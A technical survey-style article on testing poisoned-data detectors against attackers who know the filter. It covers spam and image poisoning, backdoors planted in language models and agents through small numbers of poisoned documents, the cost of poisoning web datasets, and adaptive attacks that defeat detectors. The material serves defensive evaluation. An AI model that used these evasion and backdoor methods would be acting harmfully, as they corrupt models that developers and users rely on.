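# Testing Poisoned-Data Detectors Against Attackers Who Know the Filter

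## How poisoned-data detectors work and what a test of one measures

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack on a machine-learning model in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. A poisoned-data detector, a common countermeasure, scores every training example for suspicion and removes the most suspicious ones. The defender then trains the model on the rest. Several published detectors remove nearly all the poison in their developers' own experiments. The strength of this evidence depends largely on whether the people who designed the poison knew about the detector.

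### A spam filter that strangers can teach

Spam filters are a convenient example because anyone with an email account can supply them with training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail and that the attacker can only send messages. The attacker's messages are plainly spam, so they enter the training set labelled as spam.

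SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word $w$:

$$P(w)=\frac{\text{share of spam containing } w}{\text{share of spam containing } w+\text{share of good mail containing } w}$$

In an example with invented word counts, a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.17, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 messages, each containing an entire dictionary. The word now occurs in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.69. The score of every other word in the dictionary rises too. Nelson and colleagues used 101 attack messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000. When each one contained a list of 90,000 words common in Usenet newsgroups, the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

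This "dictionary attack" is what Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call an indiscriminate attack in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and what NIST calls availability poisoning. The attacker wants to cause errors on ordinary inputs in general. A targeted attack aims to cause errors only on particular inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants the victim to miss a rival's bid, and so sends the victim spam full of the names of the rival's company, products and staff. In their test of this "focused" attack, 300 messages changed the classification of 60% of the target emails even when the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in them.

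A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes a version for email, in which the attacker appends the trigger to a tenth of the spam in the training set and relabels those messages as "good". If the attack works, the model handles ordinary mail as before but lets through spam that contains the trigger. The attacker therefore has to act twice, first to alter the training data and later to send spam containing the trigger.

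Whatever its goal, an attack may or may not change labels. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label. The dictionary messages are an example, since they are spam and the training set labels them as spam. A dirty-label attack changes labels, as the mail backdoor does. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale dirty-label attempts against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers tried to skew its classifier by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". A check for wrong labels can't detect a clean-label attack because the labels are all correct.

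Some poisoned data does little harm even when no detector removes it. *SpamDam* (2024) tested an attacker who reports harmless messages as spam to the collectors of training data for a text-message spam detector. Recall, the share of spam caught, fell by at most 1.60%. Testing a poisoned-data detector on an attack that weak reveals very little about the detector.

### Fit, score, discard, train

The detector is a separate procedure from the spam filter. It guards the data from which the spam filter learns. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, set out the general form. The defender holds a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which mixes clean examples $\mathcal{D}_c$ with poisoned ones $\mathcal{D}_p$, and cannot tell which is which. Each example has features $x$ (for mail, word counts) and a label $y$. The defender then takes four steps:

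1. Fit the detector's parameters on the whole dataset, poison included: $\beta = B(\mathcal{D})$.
2. Compute a score $s_\beta(x,y)$ for each example, where a higher score means more anomalous.
3. Discard the examples whose scores reach a threshold $\tau$. Koh and colleagues set it to drop 5% of each class.
4. Train the model on the rest.

In the simplest version, $\beta$ consists of two averages, $\mu_{\text{spam}}$ and $\mu_{\text{good}}$, and the score is a message's distance from the average of its own class, $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$. A spam message containing a whole dictionary is far from the spam average, so the detector removes it. Other detectors use the same four steps with a different score. One measures the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour, and another measures how badly a model trained on the full dataset fits the example.

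Step 1 has a weakness because the defender computes $\beta$ from data that the attacker helped write. The attacker can therefore influence $\beta$ as well as the examples judged against it. If the score is the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, a single strange message stands out because it has no close neighbours, but a few dozen near-copies of it all look normal because they are close to one another. Class averages are harder to shift with a small amount of poison, which is an advantage of crude detectors that use them.

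*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors that train a neural network on the suspect data and then look for clusters in its internal representations of the examples. This gives the attacker more influence, because the poison helps shape those representations. Some detectors use trusted data to limit the problem. The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds with 30 clean reference images per class, but its features still come from a network trained on the suspect dataset.

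### The four quantities

Qi and colleagues report four numbers for each detector, and most of the literature uses the same ones under varying names. The detection rate (also called the true-positive rate, recall or elimination rate) is the share of poisoned examples the detector removes. The false-positive rate, or sacrifice rate, is the share of clean examples it removes. The other two describe the model trained on the filtered data. The attack success rate is how often the attacker achieves their goal, which for a backdoor means how often the model gives a triggered input the attacker's chosen label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unmanipulated inputs. In an indiscriminate attack, these last two measure nearly the same thing, because the attacker's goal is to lower accuracy.

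None of them is enough on its own. For example, suppose a training set contains 10,000 clean messages, half of them spam, plus 100 spam messages that carry a trigger and are labeled "good".

| What the detector removes | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | no model | no model |
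| All mail labelled "good" | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90 poisoned, 100 clean | 90% | 1% | 70% | 97% |
| 99 poisoned, 100 clean | 99% | 1% | 2% | 97% |

A detector can get perfect detection by removing every message, or a perfect false-positive rate by removing none. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure in the second case, because a backdoor doesn't change how the model classifies ordinary mail. Removing all mail labelled "good" reduces attack success to zero, but only because the resulting model has seen nothing but spam and calls every message spam. The fourth row is the most likely to mislead readers in practice, because its detection rate is 90 per cent but the ten poisoned messages left behind are enough to plant the backdoor.

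Experiments also show that removing more of the poison doesn't always leave a weaker attack. Qi and colleagues ran a detector called Spectral Signature on several backdoor attacks, each with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It removed 94.4% of the poison from a clean-label attack, leaving about eight images, but the trigger still worked 40.8% of the time on the retrained model. Against an attack with invisible, image-specific triggers, it removed only 63.5%, leaving about 55 images, yet attack success fell to 1.1%. Attacks differ in how much poison they need, and the detection rate doesn't measure that.

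Yang and colleagues supply an example for false positives. Their detector first picks out suspicious classes and then looks for poison only within them. When they switched off the selection of classes, the average detection rate hardly moved on any of three image datasets, but the average false-positive rate went from under 2% to between 47% and 63%. (Even a rate of 2% can be expensive when nearly all the data is clean.)

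They also ran a control that should be routine: they removed as many images from each class as the detector had, but at random. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 93.6% after random removal and 0.5% with their detector, so the benefit came from which images were removed, not how many. Overall clean accuracy was 94.6% in both cases, which confirms how little it can reveal about a backdoor. It can also hide damage to clean data. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy on the attacked class was 86.3% after filtering, compared with 89.9% when they removed exactly the poisoned images, while overall accuracy was about the same.

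The same measures apply to other kinds of data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses attack success, true positives and false positives for the training data of language models. For captioned images, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *TraceGuard* that their detector removes an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones across 19 attack configurations. After training, the attack metric was 1% or less in 13 configurations but higher in the other six, which readers would not expect from the average detection rate.

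### Static and adaptive attacks

All four numbers depend on both the detector and the attack, and the choice of attack can decide the outcome. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the detector being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that detector.

Nelson and colleagues' detector, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), scores a message by how much it harms a spam filter's accuracy. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the message in question, compares the errors on 50 others, and averages the results over five random draws. In a static test, every dictionary message reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those values caught all the dictionary messages with no false alarms. The test leaves open how well RONI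 would detect messages designed to evade it.

RONI failed on the focused attack, whose damage falls on a future email that is not among the 50. Its perfect score against the dictionary attack is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack messages were enormous. At 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An attacker who knew about RONI could try shorter word lists, keep the damage per message below the threshold, and send more messages. A defender would want to know whether that would work and how many messages it would take, but Nelson and colleagues did not run such an attack. They acknowledged that attackers could adjust their messages to evade checks on size or word distribution, and chose to "avoid pursuing this arms race".

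When researchers test a new detector on attacks from earlier papers, its designers could study those attacks beforehand. In use, the order is reversed, because the attacker chooses the poison after the detector is public or after guessing its general type. A good result on older attacks shows that the detector stops them, which any useful detector must do, but it does not show what happens when the attacker adapts. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past the detectors they considered, but that attacks designed with those detectors in mind did. They warned that testing only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security". NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of worst-case testing, in which the attacker's knowledge of the defence is an explicit assumption.

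A detector can perform much worse against attacks designed to evade it. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE, a 2021 detector that searches a network's internal representations for outliers, removed between 96% and 100% of the poison from six earlier attacks. They then built two attacks designed to give poisoned and clean images similar representations. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poison from one, Adap-Blend, and none from the other.

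An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular detector. Yang and colleagues' detector removes 98.6% of Adap-Blend's poison on CIFAR-10, a good result against a difficult attack. But Adap-Blend predates that detector by years, so its designers could not have taken the detector into account, and it counts as a static attack in this test. Yang and colleagues evidently recognized this, because they also evaluated a separate attack designed for their own detector.

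Even for the same detector and attack, the result depends on the test conditions. SPECTRE removed 83.4% of Adap-Blend's poison in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but only 6.9% in Qi and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues used 500 poisoned images instead of 150, trained a different network, and supplied SPECTRE with the target class and the number of poisoned images. Qi and colleagues had found that their attacks become easier to detect as the amount of poison grows.

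The word "adaptive" can describe either a detector or an attack. In the subtitle of *TraceGuard*, "adaptive" filtering means that the detector adjusts its removal threshold to each dataset. Li and colleagues separately tested the detector against an adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of it, and they report that detection sometimes failed.

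## Specifying the attacker: knowledge, powers and poison budget

Li and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker with complete knowledge. Other attackers might know the detector's code but not the data it will run on, or might be able to replace images but not their captions. A detection rate of 95% means something different against each of them, so readers can interpret it only if the testers state what the attacker knows, what they can change, and how much of the dataset they can change.

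### What the attacker knows

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed a format for specifying an attacker. They describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then work out the best strategy for a rational attacker of that description. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters, and any feedback, such as the labels the model gives to inputs the attacker submits. Capability covers whether the attack affects training data or only later inputs, whether it changes the balance between classes, how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can alter and by how much.

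In this scheme, the attacker's strategy comes last because it follows from everything else, whereas a static test starts with an attack and readers have to infer what its designer could have known.

Biggio and colleagues wrote about classifiers in general, so a poison detector has no entry of its own in their list. A test of one needs a longer list:

| Component | How it helps the attacker | How a test can limit it |
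|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | The detector's averages and neighbours depend on it | Supply only a sample, or similar data from elsewhere |
| Features | Poison must look normal in the features that the detector measures | Hide some of them |
| Learning algorithm | Predicts what the model will learn from the poison | Have the attacker train a different model |
| Detector mechanism | Tells the attacker which score to keep low | Reveal only the general type |
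| Threshold | Tells the attacker how low is low enough | Reveal the rule but not the value |
| Random seed | Fixes random samples, starting weights and the order of examples | Draw a new seed once the poison is final |
| Test inputs | Lets the attacker aim at particular predictions | Draw them later from the same source |

An attacker can know a filter's rule without knowing its exact threshold. When a filter discards a fixed share of each class, as those of Koh and colleagues do, the threshold depends on the whole dataset. An attacker who has the clean data can calculate it almost exactly. One who has only a sample has to estimate it and leave a safety margin, which probably makes the poison weaker.

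Random seeds affect detectors that sample the data, as RONI does, and the model trained afterwards. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) ran an attack on an image classifier by an attacker who knew everything about the victim's system. Results on the attacker's own copy of the system suggested a 78% success rate, but the real rate was 70%. They traced the gap to randomness in the training software, which changed the order of the examples during training. A defender can easily keep a seed secret, so a test that reveals it to the attacker is harsher than it needs to be.

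Cinà and colleagues add test inputs to the list. They found that some attacks depend on knowing them, which earlier researchers had not stated explicitly. Koh and colleagues give their attacker the whole test set. This is reasonable because someone who wants a fake-news classifier to approve every page from one website has chosen the relevant test inputs and therefore knows them, while the defender does not.

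### Full, partial and no knowledge

An attacker with full knowledge of every component is often called a white-box attacker. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not always realistic but recommend it for evaluating defences because it gives a worst-case analysis.

An attacker at the other extreme knows only that somebody will train a model on text from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts automated comments on public web pages. This attacker can't see the training code, data or model, and doesn't know which pages the developer's crawler will collect, but can run publicly released data-filtering tools on the comments before posting them. Even someone with almost no inside knowledge may therefore know a good deal about the filter.

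Partial knowledge lies in between, and researchers usually simulate it with surrogates, which are substitutes for the parts that the attacker can't see:

1. The attacker collects data that resembles the victim's.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate model on it and, in a test of a filter, fits a surrogate detector as well.
3. The attacker designs poison with full knowledge of the surrogates.
4. The researchers insert that poison into the real training set, run the real detector, train the real model and measure the result.

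Listing the components is better than relying on the usual labels, because papers define those labels differently. For Cinà and colleagues, "black-box" attacks include those that use surrogates and partial knowledge. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences, reserve the term for attackers with only indirect influence, such as someone who puts stickers on stop signs hoping that a photograph of the signs ends up in the training data. They call everything between the extremes "grey-box". Suciu and colleagues complain that one published black-box attacker knows all the features while another sees only raw data.

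### How much secrecy is worth

Suciu and colleagues offer a finer classification called FAIL, named for its four dimensions. Features are the data features the attacker can read, Algorithm is the learning method the attacker uses to prepare the poison, and Instances are the training examples available to the attacker. Leverage, which is a power rather than a kind of knowledge, is the set of features the attacker can modify. For each dimension, they ask whether the paper presenting an attack states the attack's limits and tests them in its experiments.

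They applied the model to StingRay, a targeted clean-label attack of their own. In one experiment the attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware classifier to pass it as harmless. StingRay takes harmless apps that resemble the malicious one and adds some of its features to them, such as a request for permission to edit contacts. The altered apps still count as harmless, so a classifier trained on them learns to associate those features with harmless apps. The attacker could add at most 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 such attacks at each level of knowledge and recorded both the success that the attacker's surrogate predicted and the success on the real classifier:

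| Attacker's limits | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Knows a tenth of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Can alter only features from the app's manifest file | 32% | 32% |

Hiding features from the attacker was by far the most effective form of secrecy. It also misled the attacker, whose surrogate model predicted more success than an attacker with full knowledge would have achieved.

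Secrecy reduced the attacker's success much less on the image classifier. Actual success was 70% with full knowledge, 63% to 71% when the attacker saw only part of each image, and 65% to 67% when the attacker used a different network architecture. None of these runs included a poison filter, so they measure only the value of keeping the classifier and its data secret. Measuring the value of keeping a filter secret would need a separate experiment.

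In one of the image results, StingRay's success rose to 78% when the attacker could modify only 75% of each image. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous. But an attacker who can modify the whole image can also leave a quarter of it alone, so the best unrestricted attack should do at least as well. StingRay with full powers was evidently not the best attack available. In any test, if a weaker attacker beats a stronger one by more than chance would explain, the researchers haven't yet found the strongest attack.

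### Whether to assume that the attacker knows the filter

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle (1883) holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Biggio and colleagues make a similar argument for machine learning. They contrast "security by design" with "security by obscurity", which relies on keeping details of the system secret, and recommend assuming that as little as possible will stay secret. Koh and colleagues follow this principle by giving their attacker the clean data, the test set and the training procedure.

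The argument applies well to poison filters because researchers publish most of them, often with code, and an attacker can test poison against a local copy without alerting anyone. If a filter works only while nobody knows about it, its test results stop applying once someone finds out, and the defender may not notice.

Suciu and colleagues object that tests which overestimate attackers misrepresent the threat. Their malware results support this: an all-knowing attacker beats the system half the time, while one who can't see all the features succeeds only 3% to 12% of the time. A defender who looked only at the worst case might reject a filter that would stop every attacker it was likely to face.

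Another objection is specific to poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset and adapt. Text planted on the web in 2024 might face a filter invented later. This helps the defender only if the new filter differs from the old ones in a way that affects whether it catches the poison. Testers can measure this by tuning an attack against one detector and then running a different detector on the same poison.

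It is sensible to report results for attackers with full knowledge and with partial knowledge. The full-knowledge result shows how much protection remains if secrecy fails, and the difference between the two results shows how much the defender relies on secrecy. The malware and image results differ so much that no general rule could replace the measurement. A failed attack with partial knowledge is also ambiguous on its own, because the filter may be strong or the surrogate may be bad.

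### What the attacker can change

Koh and colleagues' attacker adds examples without changing the clean ones, while other attackers can only alter existing examples. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The attacker can't add vulnerabilities to those databases, but can tweet about the ones already there. An attacker who controlled only some of the features succeeded 6% of the time. In a similar experiment on predicting data breaches, an attacker with wide influence over the features succeeded 63% of the time, and one with limited influence succeeded 5% of the time.

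Control of labels is a separate power that researchers can measure. The StingRay attack relies on its altered apps keeping the label "harmless", which the attacker doesn't assign. To test this, Suciu and colleagues submitted such apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 made from harmless originals, 89% were still labeled harmless. Such an attacker should expect to lose about a tenth of the poison to unwanted labels before any filter runs.

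An attacker can also create mismatched examples without changing a label. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets in which the captions are fixed but the images remain on other people's websites. Their attacker finds images that already have useful captions, takes over the websites that host them, and replaces the images. Testers who specify that the attacker "cannot change labels" should therefore also specify whether the attacker can change what the labels describe.

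Many attacks also limit how visible the changes may be. Suciu and colleagues changed at most 14% of an image's pixels, because an earlier user study had found that people still labelled pictures correctly with that many changed. Such a limit makes sense if people look at the data. Koh and colleagues assume that the dataset is too large for people to check, so their poison only has to pass automated filters and may look odd to a human expert. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that attacks on uncurated web data don't need to be invisible. If nobody will inspect the data, a strict limit on visible change makes the tested attacker weaker than a real one.

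An attacker who controls the training process poses a different threat from one who can only poison the data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, distinguish data poisoning, in which the defender trains the model, from attacks in which someone else trains a backdoored model and releases it for download. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer with little computing power sends clean data to an outside company for training. A poison filter is useless in these cases because the attacker can add poison after the filter has run, or change the training objective instead. In an intermediate case, the defender trains only the last part of a model and downloads the rest. If the filter uses the downloaded part to score examples, it may be relying on a model the attacker built.

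### Share or count

Most papers give the poison budget as a percentage, but they don't all calculate it in the same way. Koh and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, and Huang and colleagues divide it by the total:

$$\epsilon=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_p|}{|\mathcal{D}_c|},\qquad \text{share of total}=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_p|}{|\mathcal{D}_c|+|\mathcal{D}_p|}=\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

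The difference hardly matters for small budgets, since 3% of the clean data is 2.9% of the total, but it does for large ones. Biggio and colleagues tested budgets of up to 50% of the total, or 20,000 attack examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. By Koh and colleagues' definition, that is a budget of 100%. If the attacker alters examples instead of adding them, the total stays the same and the clean data shrinks.

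The population the poison rate is measured against matters more. Qi and colleagues' 150 poisoned images are 0.3% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If they all carry the same label, they are about 3% of that class, which matters because many detectors examine one class at a time. For text, the unit can be a document or a token (a word or part of a word). *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the poison rate in tokens and keeps every clean document. Hu, Hu and colleagues also count tokens in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned at most 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset and still measured some effect at 0.0005%.

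A more basic problem is that a poison budget set as a percentage grows with the defender's dataset. An attacker with 0.1% of 10,000 emails controls ten messages, but 0.1% of a billion documents is a million. Whether an attacker could realistically poison that many documents depends on how difficult they are to plant, and whether the attacker needs that many depends on how models learn from them.

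### The price of poisoning the web

Carlini and colleagues worked out the cost of poisoning ten large datasets in 2022 and 2023. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so users have to download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which an attacker can buy and use to serve new images to everyone who downloads the dataset later.

Researchers identified expired domains that had hosted images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, then looked up the domains' prices and ranked them by images per dollar. For $60, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05%, or about 200,000. The price per image rises with the budget because the attacker buys the cheapest images first.

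To see whether this would be enough, they replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. A thousand images are 0.00025% of the dataset, so $60 would have bought about 40 times as many images as these attacks used.

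The prices are from that period. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. Six of the ten datasets later adopted the countermeasure the researchers recommended, a digital fingerprint that shows whether an image has changed.

Graf and colleagues have since estimated how much effort it takes to poison text through comments. Only 3.4% of the web pages in their sample had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages survived the quality filters that developers use for language-model data. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set, so an attacker has to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into it.

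The quality filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of comparable pages with ordinary comments. The first figure therefore overstates how well the filters detected poison, since they were discarding most pages with comments, poisoned or not.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who tested whether larger models need more poison. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated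 the training with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the model's output by more than 50.

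The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The number of documents required stayed roughly the same even though the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The pattern also held when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same for a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden commands to its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made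 up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies by attack. It was between 100 and 250 for gibberish and nearer 1,000 for hidden tool commands, and at least one attack on language-model data depends on the share of poison instead. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, and that packing the poison into a few training steps made it less efficient. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

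They also didn't use a filter, but their result changes how to interpret a filter's detection rate. Suppose a filter removes 90% of any set of poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 250, 25 remain, well below the 100 that failed. An attacker who expects this can plant 2,500 and get 250 through. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, that means trying about 1.9 million web pages instead of 190,000, a tenfold increase that may or may not be enough to stop the attack.

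### Results as a curve over budgets

A test at a single budget can't show this, and it can also rank defences in the wrong order. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the ranking problem on a system that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The attacker adds packets to the training data that have the same mix of bytes as a real intrusion, but in scrambled order so they do no harm. The designer has to choose between a setting that fits the training data closely and one that fits it loosely. Without an attack, the close fit performed slightly better. Once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, it performed worse than the loose fit, and its performance kept falling. The loose fit's performance hardly changed until attack packets exceeded 30% of the data.

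Another reason to vary the budget when testing poison filters is that more poison usually makes an attack stronger but can also make it easier to detect, as it did for Qi and colleagues' attacks. Similarly, *SilentCall* reports that a model trained on more poisoned than clean examples tends to misbehave even without the trigger, which exposes the backdoor. The most dangerous budget may therefore lie in the middle, with enough poison to work but too little to stand out. A researcher who tests only a large budget could miss it and report near-perfect detection.

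A useful graph plots attack success against the number of poisoned examples, with their share of the training data also marked, and has one curve for training with the filter and one for training without it. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how much extra poison the filter forces the attacker to supply, and an estimate of what poison costs shows whether an attacker could afford it. The runs with no poison give the filter's false-positive rate on clean data. Researchers should retune the attack at each budget, since the best way to hide ten examples may not be the best way to hide a thousand. They should also repeat runs with different seeds, especially near the point where the attack begins to work. *SilentCall* used four seeds for each combination in that region, because a single run could easily put the threshold in the wrong place.

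## The precedent: defences against adversarial examples that failed when re-attacked

Much of what researchers know about testing defences against informed attackers comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually very slightly, to make a trained model misclassify them. Imperceptible changes to an image of a truck, for instance, might lead a classifier to label it a frog. Unlike data poisoning, this attack happens only at test time and leaves the training data unchanged. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

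### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. These detectors inspect the inputs to a trained model, not its training data, and reject inputs that look manipulated. Carlini and Wagner tried three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its type and training method but not its parameters or exact training data.

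Even against an attacker unaware of the detector, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. One detector that had caught 99% of the examples produced by simple attacks caught 81% of those produced by the stronger attack, and only by also rejecting 28% of clean images. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

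One of those two, the kernel density detector, shows how the informed attack works. When the network assigns an image $x$ to class $t$, the detector takes the network's internal representation of the image, $h(x)$, and compares it with those of the training images in that class, $X_t$:

$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is high if $x$ resembles many training images, with $\sigma$ setting how close counts as similar. The detector rejects any image that scores below a threshold. An attacker who ignores the detector looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

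$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\,\ell(x')$$

The first term keeps the change small, $\ell(x')$ is low when the network chooses the class the attacker wants, and $c$ balances the two. The informed attacker adds the detector's score to this objective:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\,\bigl(\ell(x')+\max(-\log K(x')-\epsilon,\;0)\bigr)$$

Carlini and Wagner set $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training images, so the new term penalises an altered image only if it looks less typical than the median training image. They first ran the ordinary attack, which usually produced an image that fooled the network but not the detector. They then adjusted that image to lower the second objective until it fooled both.

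On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack worked, but the average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin noticing the changes. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against an attacker unaware of it, since 80% of the altered images had a higher density score than the originals. Hiding the training data didn't help either. On MNIST, an attacker who built a substitute detector from a separate 5% of the data succeeded with changes no larger than before.

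Another detector switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the prediction varies. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They traced the problem to their objective, whose values varied too widely in scale for the search to work. They then attacked with a new objective, which aimed to fool many copies of the network at once, each with random parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to pass an adaptive test.

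*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to evade than the individual defences.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the attacker's objective. A defence can make these attacks fail by making the gradient useless, without making the model any more robust.

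*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Their developers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that the defences could withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two, which train the model on adversarial examples, withstood attack to the level their developers had claimed.

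Some of the seven included a step with no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step when computing the model's output, but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Other defences made random changes to each input, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. The developers of one such defence had called an attack on its full range of random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

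The original results for another defence, thermometer encoding, already showed that its evaluation was flawed. Its developers reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. An attacker with full access can also use those examples, so the 80% figure had to be too high. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same kind of training achieves without the encoding.

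### The testing rules of 2019

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned these lessons into a checklist. Developers should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely enough that an experiment could refute their claim. They should attack the whole system, including any detector or preprocessing, with an objective adapted to it. They should try several kinds of attack and count the defence as failing on an input if any of them succeeds, because two attacks that each fool a model on half the inputs may together fool it on all of them.

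Many of the other rules check whether the attack itself works:

- Success should rise as the attacker's budget grows.
- With an unlimited budget, success should reach 100%, because the attacker can simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Doubling the number of search steps should make no difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- If a defence is random, the attack should succeed when the tester fixes the random choices.
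- The attack should succeed against a similar model without the defence.

If an attack fails one of these checks, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence is strong.

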